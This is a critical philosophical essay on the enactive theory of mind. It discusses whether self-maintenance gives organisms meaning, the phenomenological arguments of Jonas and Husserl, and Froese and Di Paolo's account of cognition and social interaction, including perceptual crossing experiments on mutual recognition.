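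### Whether self-maintenance amounts to meaning

Villalobos and Ward raise a stronger version of the same worry in *Living systems*. They argue that the enactive approach and Maturana's later theory start from the same biology, and that this biology doesn't support the idea that organisms are directed at a world. What a bacterium senses depends on how it moves, and how it moves depends on what it senses. This loop runs through the environment without being directed at it. We see the organism as directed towards its surroundings because we observe it from those surroundings.

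Enactive authors also appeal to the fact that organisms respond to some features of the world and not to others. Villalobos and Ward reply that a candle flame depends on oxygen and is unaffected by argon, yet nobody thinks the flame values oxygen. Likewise, the water in a mug of tea takes up material from the leaves but not from the bag. They say that if neither circular organisation nor selective response is enough for purpose on its own, enactivists must explain why the two together should be.

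They mention adaptivity and sense-making only to set them aside. This is a serious omission, because enactive authors use these concepts to explain how organisms can have purposes. A flame running out of oxygen shrinks and goes out, with no partly separate process to register the shortage and compensate for it. Adaptivity also helps with the circle. A bacterium and the sugar solution physically influence each other, but on Bogotá's account of the asymmetry condition, only the bacterium modulates the exchange. This difference between the two parts of the loop doesn't depend on the observer's point of view.

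The thermostat shows why regulation and self-maintenance have to go together. It regulates a temperature, but its owner could choose a different one without harming the thermostat. The flame may keep itself going, but it regulates nothing. A bacterium that steers by its metabolism regulates the processes that make the regulation possible, so its success or failure doesn't depend on a goal set by somebody else. This is the explanation Villalobos and Ward asked for, and it is enough to support the claim that sugar is good for the bacterium.

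It less clearly supports the claim that sugar matters *to* the bacterium. Most people would accept that rain is good for an oak tree without supposing that the oak has a point of view. Di Paolo and Thompson infer that a system has a perspective on the world from the fact that it registers conditions as better or worse. If "perspective" only means that the system's responses depend on its own needs, the inference is safe but adds little to what they have already said about regulation. If it means that the world appears to the organism in some way, they need a further argument.

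### The case for phenomenology

Bogotá thinks phenomenology has to supply this argument. He distinguishes two ways enactive authors characterise sense-making. The operational characterisation uses autonomy, adaptivity and agency, and researchers can apply it by studying mechanisms and behaviour. The phenomenological one describes an organism as having a concerned perspective on its world. On his reading, the 2018 chapter acknowledges that subjectivity is important but works mostly with autonomy and agency.

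The idea of concern comes largely from the philosopher Hans Jonas. He imagined a bodiless divine mathematician looking at a living thing. The mathematician would see matter flowing through a structure and could calculate every reaction, but would miss the organism's concern for its own continuation. Jonas thought we notice this concern because we are alive ourselves: "life can only be known by life". His critics call this anthropomorphism, arguing that we know purpose from our own experience and then project it onto creatures that may have none.

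Bogotá argues that enactivists can't escape the charge by dropping phenomenology. On its own, the operational account describes behaviour that causal mechanisms could fully explain. Sense-making would then be hard to distinguish from what Hutto and Myin call basic cognition, a selective responsiveness to the environment that is shaped by natural selection and involves no content. But he also finds a gap in Jonas's reasoning. Jonas starts by describing metabolism in terms of concern and concludes that only the living can recognise life. Concern already presupposes a perspective, so it can't justify attributing one.

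To remedy this, Bogotá reverses the order, following Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology. Husserl began with the biologist's own experience of being a living human. A biologist sees another organism as alive before any theory and without inferring it, through a form of what phenomenologists call empathy. Biology depends on this experience for its subject matter. Bogotá then identifies sense-making with what Husserl called constitution, the process through which a world shows up as meaningful. The bacterium doesn't create glucose, but glucose has its positive value only through the bacterium. For Bogotá, the bacterium is a subject in this sense, though he does not claim that it is conscious.

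This is a plausible account of how biologists come to pick out organisms, but it does much less to show that a bacterium has a perspective. Something can strike us as purposeful before we have thought about it and turn out not to be, like a leaf scuttling across the pavement. The dependence of value on the bacterium doesn't establish a subject either. A key's fit depends on there being a lock, but the lock isn't a subject for which the key has meaning. Bogotá would say that the lock has no concern for itself, but he has just said that concern can't provide the justification.

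Once he separates "appearing" from awareness, so that the world can appear to a bacterium that is aware of nothing, the word seems to describe little more than the regulated, need-dependent responses that the operational account already covers. The claim that the world appears to bacteria would be more substantial if they felt something. In *Mind in Life*, Thompson argued that sense-making doesn't require sentience, the ability to feel the presence of one's body and the world, and he connected sentience with having a nervous system. According to Bogotá, Thompson wrote in 2022 that those arguments no longer convinced him, and that he now takes more seriously the possibility that all living things are sentient, though he finds no conclusive reason to believe it.

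## From the single cell to social life

Even if every living thing can feel, a theory of mind still has to get from bacteria to people. In their 2011 article, Froese and Di Paolo propose a scheme of layers, each of which adds a requirement to the ones before it:

- Life: an autonomous system regulates itself adaptively, so things can go better or worse for it.
- Agency: the system does some of this through its interaction with its surroundings, as a bacterium does when it swims towards food.
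- Mentality: metabolism alone no longer fixes the norms that guide this interaction.
- Sociality: some of those norms concern other agents.
- Culture: some of them come from a tradition that existed before the individual did.

Each layer depends on all the earlier ones, so nothing could have social norms without being alive. But Froese and Di Paolo deny that a later layer reduces to the earlier ones, because each has its own self-sustaining patterns. These patterns can change the layers they depend on. A habit can keep itself going while it damages a person's health, and a culture's mealtimes can affect when people get hungry.

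### The cognitive gap

Froese and Di Paolo take seriously the worry that a theory of cells explains little about human minds, a problem they call the "cognitive gap". One alternative is to start with something more complex, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks did with his insect-like robots. But insects are also a long way from people, as David Kirsh pointed out in his paper "Today the earwig, tomorrow man?"

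Froese and Di Paolo first reply that every human being starts out as a single cell. If we think about individual development instead of evolution, the gap shrinks from billions of years to part of one lifetime. They add that a developing individual has help. Anthropologists had already argued that much of human cognition depends on culture, and Froese and Di Paolo extend the idea to simpler interactions, which can also let individuals do things they could not do alone.

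The point about development helps the argument less than it seems to, because a fertilised human egg contains a human genome and normally develops inside a human mother. It therefore starts with much of the evolutionary history that the argument was supposed to avoid. A bacterium, which has neither, doesn't grow into a person. To explain how an egg does, the theory would need a detailed account of development, which the 2011 article recommends but doesn't provide.

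The appeal to social support has a similar limit. Bacteria interact all the time without learning to think, so interaction can produce human cognition only in agents that already have suitable capacities. Froese and Di Paolo accept that development alone will not close the gap, and they go on to describe those capacities.

### Two definitions of cognition

In their 2011 article, Froese and Di Paolo argue that a bacterium makes sense of its surroundings but is not cognitive. Earlier enactive authors had equated cognition first with life and then with sense-making. Froese and Di Paolo object that sense-making can consist entirely of dealing with what is at hand, whereas cognition can concern things unrelated to the body's present state or surroundings. They add that a definition of cognition should eventually cover abstract thought, which has little to do with the thinker's metabolic needs.

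They take their solution from Xabier Barandiaran and Alvaro Moreno, who argue that a nervous system makes the difference. In a single cell or a plant, signals travel by chemical diffusion and can easily interfere with metabolism. Neurons signal electrochemically, so their activity can vary widely without disrupting the animal's metabolism. This allows patterns of neural activity and movement that sustain themselves.

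For Froese and Di Paolo, an agent is cognitive when it regulates its interactions with the world to maintain certain patterns, under norms that metabolism does not fully determine. Habits are their main example. Someone who always walks home by the same route strengthens the habit with each walk, although another route would serve their metabolism equally well. Froese and Di Paolo concede that the boundary of cognition is not sharp, because even a bacterium's regulatory processes are partly separate from the processes that build the cell.

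In their 2014 chapter, Di Paolo and Thompson returned to the broader definition: "Cognition, in its most general form, is sense-making". They treat abstract problem solving as a narrower kind of cognition that presupposes sense-making. A bacterium swimming towards glucose is therefore cognitive under the chapter's definition, but not under that of the 2011 article.

The disagreement is partly about terminology, since according to both texts bacteria make sense of things and people can do much more. But under the 2014 definition, the agent also regulates its conduct with respect to its own viability, which suits a bacterium better than a person who writes poems or keeps smoking. Perhaps a habit has its own viability, which smoking preserves while harming the body, but then the definition needs something like the 2011 account of habits. The earlier text is better on this point, though it leaves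 the boundary of cognition vague.

### When an encounter takes on a life of its own

The enactive account of social life began with De Jaegher and Di Paolo's *Participatory Sense-Making* (2007). They thought most research on social cognition pictured a detached observer working out other people's intentions from their behaviour. They wanted to start instead with what happens between people when they meet.

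Much of what happens when people interact is coordination, which takes little skill and can be hard to avoid. De Jaegher and Di Paolo cite an experiment in which Schmidt and O'Brien asked pairs of people to swing pendulums without synchronising them. The pairs managed this when they were not looking at each other, but tended to synchronise when they were.

Coordination can also keep an encounter going against everyone's wishes. Two people meet in a narrow corridor and both step to the same side, then both step to the other side and block each other again. Each matching step keeps them face to face, which makes another matching step likely. De Jaegher and Di Paolo conclude that the interaction has become autonomous for a few seconds, in the same sense of precarious closure that applies to a cell.

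In the enactive approach, social interaction occurs when at least two autonomous agents regulate how they affect each other, so that their interaction becomes an autonomous organisation without destroying their own autonomy. People warming each other in a crowded bus queue don't meet this definition, because nobody is regulating the exchange of heat.

The corridor is a good example of an outcome that neither person intends. De Jaegher and Di Paolo also suggest that the interaction is something over and above the two people when they say that it cannot be reduced to individual actions or intentions, but this is less clear. If each person steps towards whichever side looks free, their two dispositions and the width of the corridor are enough to predict what happens. We can't explain the pattern by studying one person alone, but studying both may be enough.

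Interaction can change what things mean to the participants. De Jaegher and Di Paolo discuss a conversation between two people over a video link with a short delay. One praises a presentation, takes the silence that follows for disagreement, and qualifies her praise. The other, who may have agreed with her at first, then gives a lukewarm answer. The delay has changed the opinion they express, though neither meant to change it. This is participatory sense-making, in which coordination between people alters their individual sense-making or makes new kinds possible.

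### Treating the other as another agent

Froese and Di Paolo keep most of the 2007 definition but rename what it defines. They call it multi-agent interaction and require the participants to be adaptive agents. They change the name because people can satisfy the definition while treating each other as mere obstacles. Bacterial colonies may satisfy it too. Someone who buys a book online depends on a large system of coordinated activity but doesn't experience the purchase as an encounter with anybody.

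For the narrower case they introduce the term socio-cognitive interaction. Here at least two cognitive agents regulate their interaction jointly, and three conditions hold:

1. A new autonomous organisation emerges that includes processes within each agent as well as those between them.
2. At least two of the participants remain cognitive agents throughout.
3. Each agent's regulation of the interaction is completed by the coordinated regulation of another.

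Their main example comes from a session filmed by the psychologist Alan Fogel. A one-year-old holds an object out to his mother, keeps his arms fairly still, and gently lets go as her hand closes around it. The third condition matters most here. The infant cannot give the object by himself, because giving succeeds only if someone accepts. His mother has to do her part and fit it to his.

The handover easily meets the second condition, since mother and infant both remain agents. Froese and Di Paolo include this condition to rule out cases such as a gazelle's final submission to a lion. They don't work through the first condition here, but it plausibly holds. The mother reaches because the infant is holding something out, and he would probably lower his arms if she ignored him.

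The infant may just have been stretching out his arms, without intending to give anything, and his mother may have turned the movement into an offer by accepting it. Froese and Di Paolo think social encounters can often start this way, for example when two children bump into each other and begin to play-fight. Even the encounter in the corridor can become social once the two people notice what is happening and sort it out together.

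None of the three conditions mentions recognising the other as another agent, although Froese and Di Paolo stopped counting the corridor encounter as social interaction because it lacked such recognition. They hope that joint regulation will produce this recognition, but they say that how it does so remains an unsolved problem. Di Paolo and Thompson don't take up the distinction in 2014. They use the 2007 paper's definition of social interaction, under which the corridor encounter counts again.

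### Finding another person by touch

A method from Auvray, Lenay and Stewart's *Perceptual interactions in a minimalist virtual environment* (2009) can test whether joint regulation produces recognition. Two people who could not see or hear each other used computer mice to move left and right along an invisible line. Participants felt a touch on the hand whenever their position, or "avatar", overlapped with an object.

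Each participant could meet three objects: the partner's avatar, a static object, and a "shadow" that copied the partner's movements at a fixed distance. All three felt the same. The only difference between the avatar and the shadow was that the partner could feel contact with the avatar and respond to it. Participants had to click when they thought they had found the other person.

Most clicks were correct. But after a single contact, participants were not significantly more likely to click if they had touched the partner than if they had touched the shadow. They succeeded because they touched each other so often. When the two avatars met, both people felt it and turned back, so they kept meeting. When someone touched a shadow, the partner felt nothing and moved on.

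Froese and Di Paolo interpret this as participatory sense-making without social cognition. The pair solved a problem that neither could solve alone, but neither could tell the other from a copy, and they reported nothing social about the experience. The last point is weak evidence because the early studies had only anecdotal reports of what participants felt.

They predicted that people would feel each other's presence if the task required them to act together. For example, a pair might have to agree on a direction and then travel as far as possible while staying in contact. Requiring joint action had led to new behaviour in computer models, but nobody had tried it with people.

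In *Minimalist approach to perceptual interactions*, Lenay and Stewart instead gave each object its own sound, and participants could then say which sound belonged to their partner. But Froese, Iizuka and Ikegami (2014), in *Embodied social interaction constitutes social cognition in pairs of humans*, pointed out that participants could have done this by noticing which moving object they heard most often. In their own experiment, they went back to silent objects and told each pair that they were a team who should help each other. Seventeen pairs played fifteen one-minute trials. Each player could click once per trial, and the team won a point for a correct click and lost one for a mistake. Nobody learned their score until the study was over.

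| Object touched | Contacts | Clicks | Clicks per 100 contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's avatar | 28,996 | 338 | 1.17 |
| Partner's shadow | 5,046 | 33 | 0.65 |
| Static object | 5,621 | 11 | 0.20 |

This time, players were nearly twice as likely to click after touching their partner as after touching the shadow, so frequent contact was not the whole explanation. They also rated how clearly they had experienced their partner when they clicked, from 1 (no experience) to 4 (clear experience). The average was 3.11 when both players clicked correctly, 2.75 when only one did, and 2.89 for wrong clicks. Correct clicks therefore went with a clearer experience than wrong clicks only when both players clicked correctly.

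The difference between joint success and wrong clicks just missed statistical significance. It became significant when Froese and colleagues excluded one player, who clicked correctly all eleven times but always reported feeling that nobody was there. This player's case suggests that people can coordinate well enough to succeed without any sense of the other person.

These results fit the prediction, but they don't show that the instruction to cooperate made the difference. The study had no comparison group without that instruction, and the researchers had also changed other things. In the original experiment, according to *Joint Perception of a Shared Object*, pairs interacted for three five-minute sessions and clicked whenever they thought they had met their partner. In the 2014 analysis, the researchers also pooled ratings from all the players and treated them as independent, although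 many came from the same players.

Froese, Zapata-Fonseca and colleagues (2020), in *The Feeling Is Mutual*, used a statistical model that allowed for this. Their sample was smaller, with ten pairs in Mexico City, and some participants had read about the method, but the pattern was similar. Players reported a clear experience of their partner for 44% of correct clicks when both were right, 20% of correct clicks when their partner was not, and 16% of wrong clicks. They report that Hermans and colleagues, using a shorter version with adolescents, also found the strongest experiences in jointly successful trials. The link between mutual recognition and a clearer sense of the other therefore looks fairly reliable.

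### Cause or part?

Enactive authors hold that interaction can be part of social cognition, while their critics hold that it only helps to cause it. Froese and colleagues report that critics of the original experiment argued that a machine clicking at random would have done about as well as the participants, because the participants spent so much time in contact with each other. The interaction led to correct answers but may have remained outside the participants' minds.

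The 2014 results deal with the objection about random clicking, since the players were sensitive to whom they had touched. But they don't rule out that the interaction is only a cause of recognition and no part of it. When two players respond to each other well, each gets better evidence that somebody is there. Each could then recognise the other using their own brain, and both would tend to be right and confident in the same trials, which is the pattern observed.

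To favour the enactive view, these experiments would have to find something that can't be explained by two individuals receiving good evidence from each other, and they don't. Showing that recognition stops without interaction wouldn't be enough, because people can't recognise a face without oxygen either, and nobody thinks the air in the room is part of recognising it.

Froese and colleagues consider the bolder possibility that two players might share a single experience. They suggest that activity in the two brains may have become integrated, noting that when both players clicked correctly, their clicks often came within seconds of each other. They didn't record brain activity, though *An open-source perceptual crossing device for investigating brain dynamics during human interaction* has since presented a tool for studying it. Even if the two brains were synchronised, both might simply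 be responding to the same touches.

### Inherited norms and language

The infant's mother may accept his gift because that is what one does when somebody offers something. Neither of them invented this norm during the encounter. Froese and Di Paolo acknowledge that their definition, which concerns what the participants do at the time, misses this part of human social life.

Pierre Steiner and John Stewart argued in 2009 that social life involves heteronomy, meaning that people conform to structures they inherit, and that only interactions shaped by such structures count as social. Froese and Di Paolo reply that this definition would exclude all nonhuman animals, including our closest primate relatives. They prefer to treat inherited norms as characteristic of culture rather than sociality.

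That choice of words seems reasonable, but it makes their main example less useful. If the mother's response depends on a cultural norm, the handover isn't a clear case of sociality without culture. Animals that feed their young or offer gifts in courtship would be better examples. Froese and Di Paolo mention both, but they doubt that animals have the general roles of giver and receiver, as opposed to feeder and fed.

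They also leave open how inherited norms become part of an individual. Robinson Crusoe went on behaving like an Englishman alone on his island, where no interaction constrained him. Froese and Di Paolo see a clue in how an autonomous interaction already constrains its participants from outside, as in the corridor encounter. But that encounter ends in seconds, whereas Crusoe kept his manners for years. They suggest that social learning explains the difference and leave the details to future research.

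Much of that learning takes place through language, which the 2011 article covers only briefly. In a note to the Spanish translation, Froese and Di Paolo refer readers to *Linguistic Bodies* (2018), which Di Paolo wrote with Elena Clare Cuffari and Hanne De Jaegher. In that book, the three try to derive language from participatory sense-making. They begin with a conflict like the one in the corridor, between what each person is trying to do and where the interaction is taking them, and treat language as growing out of the shared practices people develop for handling such conflicts.
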